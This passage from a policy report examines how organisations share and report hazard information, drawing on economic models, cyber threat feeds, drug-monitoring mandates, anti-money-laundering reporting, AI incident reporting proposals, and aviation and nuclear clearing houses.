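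Gordon and colleagues suggested charging each firm for the other's losses, minus a fixed subsidy, so that each would take those losses into account. But whoever set the charges would need to know what every firm stood to lose and how each firm's spending affected its risk. Lawmakers would probably find it easier to require firms to monitor as well as share.

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) presents a model that adds customers and prices, and in it firms do share voluntarily. Two firms selling competing products first choose how much to invest in security and how much to share, then set their prices. A firm that shares information about its breaches risks a leak, which would drive customers away. But customers also have more confidence in a firm if they know its rival shares security information with it.

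Each firm has an indirect reason to share. When one firm shares, its rival's product becomes more attractive and the rival can charge more, which lets the first firm raise its own price too. Both firms share something if this gain exceeds the expected cost of leaks from a small disclosure. They never share everything, because Gal-Or and Ghose assumed that the cost of leaks eventually outweighs the gain. If customers do not reward sharing, the firms share nothing.

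In the model, close competitors share more because they gain more from softer price competition, and large firms share more because their gains grow with their sales. Sharing also encourages investment in security, the opposite of what Gordon and colleagues found. The incentive to share weakens if security costs rise with every unit sold, because a helpful warning then lowers the rival's unit costs and lets it cut its prices.

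Even in this more optimistic model, firms share less than would maximise their joint profits, and that amount is itself less than would be best for society once customers' interests are counted. Gal-Or and Ghose concluded that governments should encourage firms to coordinate their sharing, provided the firms did not use this coordination to fix prices.

The two models give different results mainly because only one includes customers who reward sharing. Customers may learn that a company has joined a sharing scheme, but they can rarely tell how much it contributes. A company can therefore gain their trust by joining and avoid the drawbacks of sharing by withholding information. Both models are theoretical, and little evidence was available to test them when they appeared. Gordon and colleagues cited a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a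 security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified its industry's sharing centre.

### A voluntary feed of cyber threats

Since 2016 the US government has run a free, voluntary service called Automated Indicator Sharing. CRS's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), a briefing from Congress's research service, explains that participants connect a server to the government's, receive signs of attack such as the address of a malicious website, and can send in their own. The 2015 Act also protects companies against lawsuits and antitrust claims for sharing such information, so neither price nor legal risk should have deterred many of them.

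Participation nevertheless fell from 304 organisations in 2020 to 88 in 2023, then rose to 105 in 2024. These are the latest figures in *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a review by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security. The number of participants from outside the federal government fell from 252 in 2020 to 87 in 2024. The other 18 participants in 2024 were federal bodies.

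Very few participants supplied most of the information. All participants together shared about 12 million indicators and defensive measures in 2020 but only 810,000 in 2022, after a federal body that had supplied about 9 million stopped taking part. The total rose to 10.3 million in 2024, mainly because a cybersecurity company joined that March. This company supplied 89% of the material in the collection open to all participants. Its contribution already pools data from its own customers, but the service could shrink again if it left.

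Free riding is only one possible explanation. DHS OIG criticised the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which runs the service, for doing too little to recruit participants. CISA officials said that many security products did not properly support the data format and that some federal bodies lacked the money or staff to prepare indicators for others. Users also found it hard to pick out the indicators relevant to their industry. DHS OIG asked 135 participants for their views, but only ten replied, all private organisations. The participants it interviewed found the service useful.

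Organisations may also have moved to other channels. IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), which combines reviews by seven inspectors general, found that sharing of threat information improved over 2023 and 2024. Federal bodies also used email, written reports, websites and meetings. But the Treasury did not use the service to receive indicators, and the Department of Commerce shared them only when required. GAO's *Implementation of CISA 2015*, from Congress's audit office, credits the Act with the development of automated sharing tools, which organisations outside the federal government had previously lacked.

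Thirty-five business associations have asked Congress to extend the Act, and with it the voluntary arrangement, until 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The Act would otherwise lapse on 11 December 2026. The participation figures show that a free service with legal protection can still depend on one or two contributors, but not how many would have contributed if sharing had been a legal duty.

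### Compulsory checking of drug records

American states have tested compulsion more directly while trying to prevent the misuse of opioid painkillers. A patient who wants more opioids than any one doctor would prescribe can visit several doctors, each of whom sees an ordinary request. Nearly every state has therefore set up a prescription drug monitoring programme, a database of prescriptions for controlled drugs that doctors can search before they prescribe. Some states let doctors decide whether to search it, and others require them to.

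Few doctors searched prescription drug monitoring databases voluntarily. *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare* (Buchmueller and Carey, 2017) reports that fewer than one physician in ten created a login in the first year of Florida's programme. Doctors complained about paperwork, interference with their clinical work and the difficulty of interpreting a patient's history. When New York made checking compulsory in 2013, daily searches rose from fewer than 400 to more than 40,000.

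Buchmueller and Carey analysed the insurance claims of a random 5% sample of people with drug coverage under Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme for older and disabled people. Between 2007 and 2013, seventeen states introduced a programme without compulsory checking, and ten introduced compulsory checking, nearly always by strengthening an existing programme. The researchers compared changes in each group with changes over the same period in states that had not adopted such a law.

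Programmes without compulsory checking had no measurable effect on misuse. Where checking was compulsory, the share of opioid users who had five or more prescribers within six months fell by 8%, and the share who used five or more pharmacies fell by more than 15%. Only 2.3% of opioid users had five or more prescribers to begin with. The broadest laws, which required doctors to check every patient, not only those they suspected, reduced excessive quantities the most.

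Two checks support the view that the laws caused these changes. Before the laws took effect, trends in the states that adopted them were generally similar to trends elsewhere. The laws also had no effect on prescriptions for statins or antidepressants, which the programmes were not meant to restrict. Buchmueller and Carey kept their main conclusions in the version they published in 2018.

However, compulsory checking had no statistically significant effect on opioid poisonings. Residents of states with compulsory checking also began to get more of their opioids from prescribers in other states. Some patients seem to have avoided the checks this way, since the state databases were barely connected.

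Other research is mixed on whether these programmes reduce opioid use and overdose deaths. A 2016 study by Dowell and colleagues, cited by Buchmueller and Carey, linked compulsory checking to fewer overdose deaths. Mitchell, in a later summary for Texas A&M University, describes programmes with compulsory checking as the most effective at reducing opioid use. But the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, estimates in *Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs* that monitoring programmes reduced opioid distribution by 7.7% and increased total opioid overdose deaths by 17.5%, as deaths from black-market drugs rose. These estimates cover monitoring programmes in general, so they do not isolate the effect of compulsory checking.

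Both kinds of programme already collected the prescription data, so the comparison concerns a duty to read pooled records, not a duty to supply them. It is the best evidence here that compulsion can change what professionals do with scattered warnings. It is also relevant to cases where a warning arrived but nobody opened it, as when the Southport boy's new school received his file. A law that only compels organisations to send information may achieve little, as a database does when few doctors search it.

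### The case for a duty and the case against

The simplest argument for a duty is that it increases participation. Data from three organisations out of ten is much less useful than data from all ten, and those that volunteer may not be typical. A duty also makes it easier to interpret a lack of reports. When an organisation sends nothing to a voluntary scheme, analysts cannot tell whether it saw nothing or chose not to report. If it has a duty to report and generally complies, they can treat its silence as evidence that nothing reportable happened.

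A duty also addresses the problem in the economic models, where each firm would gain if all shared but none wants to share more than it must. A company may accept having to disclose its near misses if its rivals must disclose theirs. Congress moved partly in this direction in 2022, when it passed a law requiring certain organisations to report cyber incidents and ransom payments. According to CRS, the government wanted a more complete picture of attacks than voluntary reports had given it.

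Opponents reply that a law requiring reports cannot make them candid. Staff who expect a regulator to read their words may write less down, or have a lawyer cut the account to the legal minimum. Gordon and colleagues cite Ziv's earlier work on trade associations, which showed that firms have a reason to misstate their costs to one another unless the association makes honesty worthwhile. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by asking for checkable facts, such as when a valve stuck and for how long, and by limiting when reports can be used to punish those who make them. They can also keep a voluntary channel open for suspicions and opinions. The objection remains strong for near misses that only the people involved know about, because nobody else would notice that a report was missing.

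A duty may also produce defensive reporting, in which organisations send in everything so that nobody can accuse them of leaving something out. Heavy fines make this more likely. Suppose the ten organisations in the counting example send nine trivial reports for every real event in an ordinary quarter. The clearing house then expects 100 reports. If the real events double while the trivial reports stay at 90, it receives about 110, but it would receive at least that many by chance in 17% of ordinary quarters. With the trivial reports included, the full pool is only slightly more informative than a single organisation's records were in the original example.

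Sorting the reports by type would restore most of what was lost, if organisations labelled them properly. Users of the government's cyber feed told CISA that the difficulty of filtering indicators troubled them more than the number of indicators, and some avoided uncategorised ones. A narrow definition of what organisations must report would also help, though it would exclude some events whose importance nobody had foreseen.

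Small firms also object that much of the cost of reporting is fixed, since even a firm with one event a year needs somebody who knows the rules and can prepare the report. Gal-Or and Ghose found that small firms gain less from sharing than large ones. Lawmakers could exempt small firms or let them file a shorter form, but every exemption removes records from the pool, and those records may include the only sign of a hazard.

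Another option, which CRS raises for cyber indicators, is to place the duty on organisations that already collect threat information from many others, such as cybersecurity firms and cloud providers. A few large reporters could then cover thousands of small customers with little burden on those customers. But they could share only what reaches their own systems, which would exclude, for example, a technician's remark that a pump had been behaving oddly.

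## Deciding what must be reported, by whom and how fast

A narrow definition of reportable events can keep trivial reports from overwhelming a clearing house, but it is only one part of a *trigger*, the condition that makes a report compulsory. Lawmakers also have to decide whom the duty covers, how sure the reporter must be, when the deadline starts to run, what the first report must contain and when to update it. A 24-hour deadline achieves little if a company may first take six weeks to decide whether an event counts.

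### The parts of a trigger

The best choices depend on what the reports are for. Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe a system using seven dimensions.

| Dimension | Options | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning from events; holding someone to account | Aviation: separate systems, some run by regulators and some not |
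| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, staff, users, victims or outsiders; regulators or other bodies | Pesticides: reports from farm workers, doctors and poison control centres |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Coast Guard: one contact point that forwards each type to the right agency |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, exposure to the hazard, near miss or harm | Hospitals: a duty to report severe incidents |
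| Enforcement | Voluntary or compulsory | Medical devices: about 90% of reports in the central database from manufacturers under a duty |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Companies under a duty: usually open or confidential |
| What happens next | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Dams: a directory that combines federal, professional and private records |

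Few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because the two need opposite designs. Staff who fear a fine will not volunteer their mistakes, but a regulator that has promised not to fine anyone cannot hold a negligent company to account. A country that wants both may therefore need a separate system for each.

A reporting duty works best if it covers whoever hears about events first. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. If AI users behave similarly, a duty on developers alone would miss many complaints that reach only the deployer.

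A reporting deadline depends on how certain a company must be before the clock starts. Suppose an engineer notices odd logins at 9 a.m. on Monday. At noon on Wednesday the security team concludes that someone has broken in, and on Friday the board decides that the break-in matters to investors. A 72-hour clock that starts at the first sign runs out on Thursday morning, before anyone knows much. If it starts when the company reasonably believes there was a break-in, it runs out at noon on Saturday. American listed companies have four business days from when they decide that an incident is material, so their deadline would be the following Thursday. Defence contractors have 72 hours, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*, so one company may face several deadlines for the same event.

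Starting the reporting period later produces better reports, but it also rewards a company for investigating slowly. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures in finance, addresses this with two time limits. A bank must report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no more than 24 hours after becoming aware of it.

### Two laws on cyber incidents

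The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, shows how long these choices can take. The Act left the details to CISA, the cybersecurity agency, which proposed a rule in April 2024. CISA then missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and its own target of May 2026, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). It sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), so the duty was not yet in force and its terms could still change.

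Under the proposal, the duty would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, such as energy, healthcare and communications (Mondaq (2026)). Most small businesses would be exempt. An organisation would have to report a "substantial" incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had occurred. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) lists what makes an incident substantial: a serious loss of data or access to it, a serious effect on safety, major disruption to operations, or a serious compromise through another company. Deciding whether an incident meets this test takes judgement. An organisation would also have to report a ransom payment within 24 hours, even if the attack was not substantial. This duty requires almost no judgement, because a company knows whether and when it paid.

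The EU's NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, requires organisations to report incidents in stages to a national response team or authority. Each member state has to write the directive into its own law.

| | CIRCIA, as proposed in 2024 | NIS2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who | About 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors | Mainly medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors |
| Which events | Incidents with substantial actual effects | Incidents that have caused, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others |
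| Start of the clock | Reasonable belief that the incident occurred | Awareness of the significant incident |
| Within 24 hours | Report of any ransom payment, counted from the payment | Early warning |
| Within 72 hours | Incident report | Fuller notification |
| Afterwards | Further reports when important new information emerges | Final report within a month of the notification |

In the early warning under NIS2, the organisation only has to say whether it suspects a malicious or unlawful act and whether the incident could affect other countries. Within 72 hours it must add a first assessment of the severity and impact, and any technical traces of the attack it has found. The final report covers the probable cause and the remedies. If the incident is still going on after a month, the organisation sends a progress report at that point and the final report within a month of dealing with the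 incident.

Staged reporting suits hazards that spread. If an attacker is breaking into ten new organisations a day, a warning after 24 hours rather than 72 could spare twenty organisations, provided the authority passes it on at once. Wei and Heim think staged reports may also suit severe AI incidents, because an early notice lets officials decide whether to respond while the company investigates. However, staged reporting creates extra paperwork for the people trying to stop the attack. CIRCIA would reduce duplication in another way, by excusing organisations that have already reported to a federal agency with which CISA has an information-sharing agreement.

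NIS2 also requires earlier reporting, because it includes incidents that could cause severe disruption but have not yet done so. This covers more warnings, but organisations must judge how much disruption an incident could cause, and two companies with the same incident may decide differently whether to report it.

### Where to set the threshold

Vague reporting thresholds make it easier for companies to avoid reporting. Wei and Heim describe carmakers that had to give the US road safety regulator documents about safety defects. The rules did not make clear which documents counted, and manufacturers denied that defects existed or that they affected safety. One later recalled cars for the problem it had disputed.

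A precise reporting threshold can leave a gap that companies use. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting laws, and companies then failed to report thefts where the thief had also taken the encryption key. Research by Kesari, cited by Wei and Heim, found that consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this gap.

Precise thresholds can also go out of date. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, a figure the Treasury set in 1972. If it had risen with inflation, it would have been $72,880 in 2023, and banks would have filed at least 90% fewer reports in each year since 2014, according to regreport.info's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). GAO, Congress's audit office, counted roughly 167 million reports between 2014 and 2023, of which law enforcement agencies opened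 about 5.4% in the main government database. Criminals also know the threshold and can split a large deposit into smaller ones to stay below it.

Since 1996 banks have had to file suspicious activity reports, which depend on their judgement, as well as cash reports, which depend on a fixed sum. According to *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects both, banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million cash reports that year. Reports to FinCEN started 11.7% of the tax agency's criminal investigations. Suspicious activity reports started 89.3% of those investigations and cash reports 9.2%. If the reports that started investigations were all filed that year, a suspicious activity report was roughly forty times as likely as a cash report to start one. Cash reports also provide background on people already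 under suspicion, and two-thirds of the investigations had a main subject who appeared in one.

A search engine can hold millions of reports at little cost, but analysts' time is limited. In 500 hours, analysts can spend five hours on each of 100 reports, but only fifteen minutes on each of 2,000. They could instead spend 100 hours skimming all 2,000 for three minutes each, then use the other 400 hours to spend five hours on each of the 80 most worrying. This works only if they can recognise those 80 in three minutes each. The form therefore needs to begin with the details analysts use for sorting, such as the type of event, its severity and whether it is still going on.

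### Fines that make reports worthless

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) explains how heavier penalties for failing to report can backfire. In its model, a bank can pay to monitor a transfer, which gives it an imperfect sign of whether the customer is laundering money. The bank then decides whether to file a report. The government sees only whether the bank filed, not how suspicious the bank was, and chooses how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it later proves laundering in a transfer the bank did not report, but never for reporting an innocent customer.

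Suppose 100 of 1,000 transfers are criminal and the bank's sign is right nine times in ten. Then 90 criminal and 90 innocent transfers look suspicious, and if the bank reports only those 180, half of its reports are correct. Suppose also that, given its costs, the government does best to investigate each transfer with a probability equal to the chance that it is criminal. It then investigates 90 of the reported transfers and about ten of the other 820, and catches about 45 launderers. If the bank reports all 1,000, the government can't tell which transfers look suspicious, so it investigates 100 at random and catches only ten launderers.

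The size of the fine determines which of these happens. Suppose monitoring costs the bank $10 per transfer and filing a report costs $100. Of the transfers that look innocent, 1.2% are criminal, and the government investigates 1.2% of those that go unreported. A bank that doesn't report an innocent-looking transfer therefore has a 0.015% chance of a fine. If the fine exceeds about $672,000, filing a report is cheaper than taking that chance, so the bank reports everything. If the fine is below about $25,500, the bank saves money by not monitoring at all. Only fines between these two figures lead to useful reports.

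The upper limit falls as the crime becomes more harmful. If the harm rises by 50%, the government investigates unreported transfers 50% more often, and the limit drops to about $448,000. Takáts concluded that fines on banks should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, although the United States had raised them after the September 11 attacks. Another remedy is to charge banks for each report. In the example, a $100 fee would double the upper limit.

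Much of the trouble comes from assuming that a report must be a yes or no. If banks could grade their suspicion on the form, and nobody later punished them for an honest low grade, they could protect themselves by filing and still tell investigators which reports mattered.

American figures up to 2004 fit the model. Takáts found that FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Banks' annual reports increased by about 20,000 each year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 each year after 2001. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. Prosecutors may also have changed their priorities after 2001, so the figures do not establish that over-reporting caused the decline.

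The evidence from Italy is mixed. *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) examined the years 2009 to 2012, after Italy had told banks to rely more on their own judgement and less on fixed criteria. It concluded that mistaken reports had probably increased while missed cases had become rarer, though the missed cases had to be inferred from a model. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that supervisors inspected in 2012 and 2013 with banks they did not inspect. Inspected banks later filed more reports, mainly where the supervisor had followed up with a reprimand, fine or other action. The increase included high-risk reports as well as poor ones.

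This last result is compatible with the model, in which pressure improves reporting only up to a point. Italian banks may have been below that point. An inspection can also teach a bank what to look for, which a fine alone does not. The Italian evidence is a reason for lawmakers writing a new sharing duty to start with inspections and moderate penalties, and to check whether the share of useful reports is falling before raising the penalties.

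American banks now file more suspicious activity reports than ever, up from 4.3 million in 2022. In a FinCEN survey, 91% of users who searched the agency's data found the data valuable, but FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit what the survey can show. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed judging banks by how well their anti-money-laundering programmes work rather than by whether they follow procedures. National Law Review's *FinCEN Director's Congressional Testimony Signals a New Era for BSA/AML Compliance* (2026) describes fewer low-value reports as one of the proposal's aims.

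### Near misses: compel, invite or sample

Most events worth learning from cause no harm. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate, there may be up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. A duty to report all these events in full would therefore overwhelm most clearing houses.

Mandatory reporting makes most sense for near misses that are serious and leave a record. International health rules already require countries to report even a single case of some diseases, such as smallpox. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) propose a similar short list of reportable events for AI, including theft of a model's weights and loss of the developer's control over a model. They would require a report before any harm occurs if there is little time to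 act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. They found that AI laws in the EU and California mostly require reports only after harm occurs.

Voluntary reporting suits near misses that only the people involved know about. It has worked in aviation, but that success has been hard to copy. When the US rail regulator set up a similar scheme, only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, according to Wei and Heim. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, point out that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced records that analysts could not compare. They recommend combining compulsory, voluntary and public reporting. NIS2 combines the first two, requiring reports of significant incidents and inviting reports of near misses.

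Sampling is a third possibility. Suppose ten companies together log 3,000 near misses a quarter, and the clearing house has time to study 100. It could require each company to keep a simple count, then pick one event in 30 at random and ask for full details. If one fault causes 10% of the near misses, the sample will include about ten examples, enough to notice. But a fault that causes only three of the 3,000 has a 90% chance of not appearing in the sample. Sampling therefore works for common faults, but the short compulsory list and the open invitation are still necessary for rare ones.

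### Patterns that no single company can see

Reporting thresholds that look sensible for one company can hide a hazard that affects many. If each of the ten organisations in the earlier counting example had to report only after five events in a quarter, events could double from the usual one to two at all ten and none would report.

DORA solves part of this problem. It requires a financial company to report its smaller incidents together if they share a root cause and their combined effect is large enough. But a company can combine only the incidents it knows about. If a faulty AI model causes one small error at each of fifty banks, each bank may know only about its own, so this rule would not require any of them to report it.

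Gomez and colleagues wrote eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need international attention and applied them to ten cases. Five qualified for escalation, two for an alert and three for neither. One criterion groups incidents that share a technical fault, a model capability or a context of use within a set period. Two cases qualified for escalation only because of this grouping, since no single incident in them would have been enough. In one, users of the Grok image generator made about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. In the other, about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts.

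The test is small, and the people who ran it also wrote the criteria. On a literal reading of the scale, neither case reached the required severity in any one category of harm, even after grouping, so the result seems to have depended on the assessors' judgement. The criteria also excluded a case that matters for any sharing duty, in which OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The case failed the first criterion because AI had not caused the attack. A reporting trigger that requires AI to be a cause will miss warnings an AI company happens to have about people.

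Some harms have no clear beginning, such as the distress among ChatGPT users. If developers had to report every such harm, they would be reporting every day, and the reports would soon become meaningless. Gomez and colleagues suggest following the example of banks, which expect some fraud and raise an alarm only when losses exceed a set limit. An AI developer would report an unusual rise in the rate of harm. But developers measure such harms in different ways, so their rates cannot yet be added or compared.

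No company can know when a pattern across companies exists, so the law has to split the reporting duty into two stages. Each company would first send short, standard records of minor events to a body that compares them. If that body found a match, it would notify the companies concerned, which would then have to send full reports.

A government agency is the most obvious operator. CISA took a step towards this role in November 2026, when it introduced a form that describes attackers' methods in a standard vocabulary. According to MeriTalk, this helps analysts connect incidents that look unrelated. Filling in the form is still voluntary for organisations outside the federal government.

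An agency can also ask companies to search for a match. Through FinCEN, investigators can ask thousands of financial institutions whether they hold accounts for a suspect. In 2025 they made 1,065 requests about 6,883 people and organisations, and received 64,259 positive answers. A clearing house that received a worrying record from one AI developer could likewise ask the other developers whether they have matching records. This needs far fewer routine reports, but somebody must first recognise that the first record is worrying.

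Cloud hosts and security companies could run a pattern trigger, but only for their own customers. Companies could also compare records with each other. More than 7,200 American financial institutions have registered to do so under an information gateway, but only about 1.4% of suspicious activity reports in 2025 mentioned such an exchange. Rival AI developers would also have to consider competition law.

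A government operator can draw on intelligence that companies cannot easily obtain. One case in the stress test was a group of influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence. Intelligence analysts, journalists and outside auditors uncovered the connection, and Gomez and colleagues concluded that even complete access to every developer's logs would not have revealed it.

Any operator will also find patterns that are due to chance. If an operator watched 300 kinds of event, and chance alone reached the pooled threshold for each kind once in 70 years, it would get about one false alarm every quarter. The operator can limit the work this creates by demanding full reports only from companies whose records match, and by dropping the demand once the first few reports show unrelated causes.

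## The body that collects reports and what it sends back

A clearing house that finds a pattern makes nobody safer until it tells the organisations at risk. The *return flow* is the information it sends to them and to the organisations that reported. In the earlier example, three signs each put the probability of a hazard at about 1% alone, but at about 50% together. If the three organisations have to report to an agency that sends nothing back, only the agency learns that the probability is about 50%, and none of the three has any more reason to investigate than before.

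In 1974 the approach instructions for Washington's Dulles airport were ambiguous, and a United Airlines crew descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain ridge. United had an internal reporting scheme and warned its own pilots, but nobody had the job of warning other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA airliner hit the same ridge, killing all 92 people on board.

### From report to warning

After the TWA crash, the FAA began to collect reports from the whole industry. Pilots hesitated to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had no power to punish anyone, to receive and analyse the reports, as *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* explains. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in 1976. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others voluntarily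 report unsafe events and hazardous situations to it.

Two ASRS analysts first read each report within three days and decide whether it needs immediate action, such as a warning about a dangerous condition at an airport (General Aviation News, 2019). An urgent report can be missed if too many others arrive with it. ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019, or more than 400 every working day (NASA, 2021). Nuclear plants have a similar problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advises them to set screening thresholds because better reporting brings in more issues of more kinds.

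The clearing house also has to remove identities, but if it did so as soon as a report arrived, nobody could ask the reporter a follow-up question. ASRS analysts sometimes phone a reporter to clarify an account, so NASA keeps the name until the analysts have finished and then returns that part of the form to the reporter. Even with the name removed, colleagues might recognise the reporter from the date, the airport and the type of aircraft, but an alert without those details may be too vague to use.

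Next, analysts match reports of the same event. NASA asks both pilots in an incident to report separately, so it expects duplicates. According to a NASA presentation from about 2010, 20% of reports were matched to unique events. Matching prevents double counting and can also fill in missing facts. Wei and Heim write that air traffic staff supplied 7% of the FAA's reports of aircraft striking birds and other wildlife, and added information to another 7% that had also come from other sources. However, a small error can prevent a match, as the misspelled name did in the 2009 airliner plot.

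Analysts can sometimes match records without seeing identities. In a trial that Singapore announced in May 2026, five banks pool transaction data to detect scams. They first replace each account number with a code that only the contributing bank can trace back, according to The Business Times' *MAS partners banking industry to tap AI, machine learning*. This technique, called hashing, always turns the same input into the same code, so if two banks use the same method, analysts can see that both have dealt with the same account. The method has to include a secret key, because otherwise anyone could hash every possible account number and compare the results with the codes.

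Analysts then have to decide whether the matched reports point to a hazard. The number of reports is not a reliable measure of how often something happens, because pilots choose whether to report and the number of flights changes. The reference entry *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* states that the system's data are not statistically valid, although people often use them as if they were. The system's intake fell to 65,656 reports in 2020 because the pandemic had grounded much of the industry.

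If NASA finds a hazard in a report, it alerts people who can correct it. By its own figures, NASA had received over 1,485,000 reports and issued over 6,350 alerts by September 2017, or about one alert for every 230 reports. Many of the other reports go into a public database, a newsletter or research. An alert can fail because it reaches the wrong person or because it omits the crucial fact, as the nuclear regulator's account of the Davis-Besse near miss did.

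The last step is to check that recipients acted. NASA can't order them to act, and even an agency with that power may leave a known hazard in place. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Reagan National airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other.

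NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* concluded that the FAA had not analysed such data sufficiently or acted on them in time. Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* reports that a working group recommended moving or removing the helicopter route after an airliner came within 200 feet of a helicopter, but that the FAA did neither. FedScoop reports that the Army was unaware of some of the risks around the airport.

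### Who takes part and what they get back

Clearing houses differ most in whether anyone has to take part and in what they send back.

| System | Who runs it | Who takes part | What comes back | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO (nuclear power) | An institute funded by the plants' owners | Every US nuclear operator; formally voluntary | Lessons from events, some with actions that plants must take | Days for the gravest events; longer for full analyses |
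| ASRS (aviation) | NASA, with FAA funding | Individuals, voluntarily | Alerts, a newsletter, a public database | First reading within three days |
| ASIAS (aviation) | The FAA and the industry | Airlines, voluntarily | Comparisons with other airlines; studies of particular hazards | Often months for a study |
| Regulation 376/2014 (aviation) | National authorities and the EU's aviation safety agency | Aviation staff and organisations, by law | Full access for authorities; limited data for companies on request | 72 hours for each stage of reporting; about three months for the final analysis |
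| Sector sharing centres (cybersecurity) | Usually non-profit bodies run for their members | Mostly fee-paying volunteers | Alerts, technical signs of attack, discussions | Minutes for automated feeds; hours or days for analysis |
| COSMIC (banking) | Singapore's central bank | Six banks, voluntarily | Answers, warnings and a shared watchlist | A "reasonable" time |

### The nuclear industry's institute

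American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. Its staff screen events at US and foreign plants for problems that could happen elsewhere. They send the lessons to every plant, and for the most serious events they also specify what each plant must do. Four days after the earthquake and tsunami that wrecked Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, INPO told American plants to check their equipment for coping with fires, floods and loss of power.

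INPO also checks whether plants have acted. Its teams visit each plant about every two years and grade it, and the companies' chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting. The industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explains that rivals accept this because another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them.

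Regulators have put part of the duty on the recipient of reports. An older international standard, quoted in IAEA's *Best practices in the utilization and dissemination of operating experience*, requires a plant's operator to "obtain and evaluate" information about experience at other plants. After Three Mile Island, the US regulator required plants to have procedures for getting lessons from other plants to their staff. These rules address a problem at Three Mile Island, where reports about other plants could sit unread for months.

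Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO probably contributed, but the regulator was also imposing new rules on training, control rooms and emergency procedures, and competition in electricity markets gave owners another reason to avoid shutdowns. Every operator joined INPO, so researchers can't compare its members with similar American plants outside it. INPO also keeps most of its reports and grades confidential, which makes independent study harder.

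In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant that had the near miss in 1977, found that leaking coolant had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only about a centimetre of lining to hold back the pressure. Other plants had already reported cracks that could cause such leaks, and the regulator had asked vulnerable plants to inspect for cracks by the end of 2001. Davis-Besse's owner argued for a delay, and the regulator let the plant run until February 2002. The regulator concluded in its own review that it, the plant and the industry had all failed to follow up on relevant experience.

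### Pooled flight data and compulsory reports

ASRS depends on someone noticing an event and choosing to report it. The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS), which began in 2007, adds data from flight recorders, so it can detect events that no pilot reported. Airlines contribute these data and their staff's reports voluntarily, and the participating airlines operate nearly all US airline flights. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, analyses the data for the FAA and the industry. An airline can compare its record with the combined record of the others but cannot see any individual rival's.

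In one early study, analysts mapped cockpit warnings of high ground and found clusters around the San Francisco Bay. The FAA changed procedures there. No single airline could easily have told whether its own pilots or the routes were causing the warnings. But in 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that ASIAS still needed to get better at predicting and communicating risks. The NTSB's findings on Reagan National support the same concern, since plenty of data existed about the danger there.

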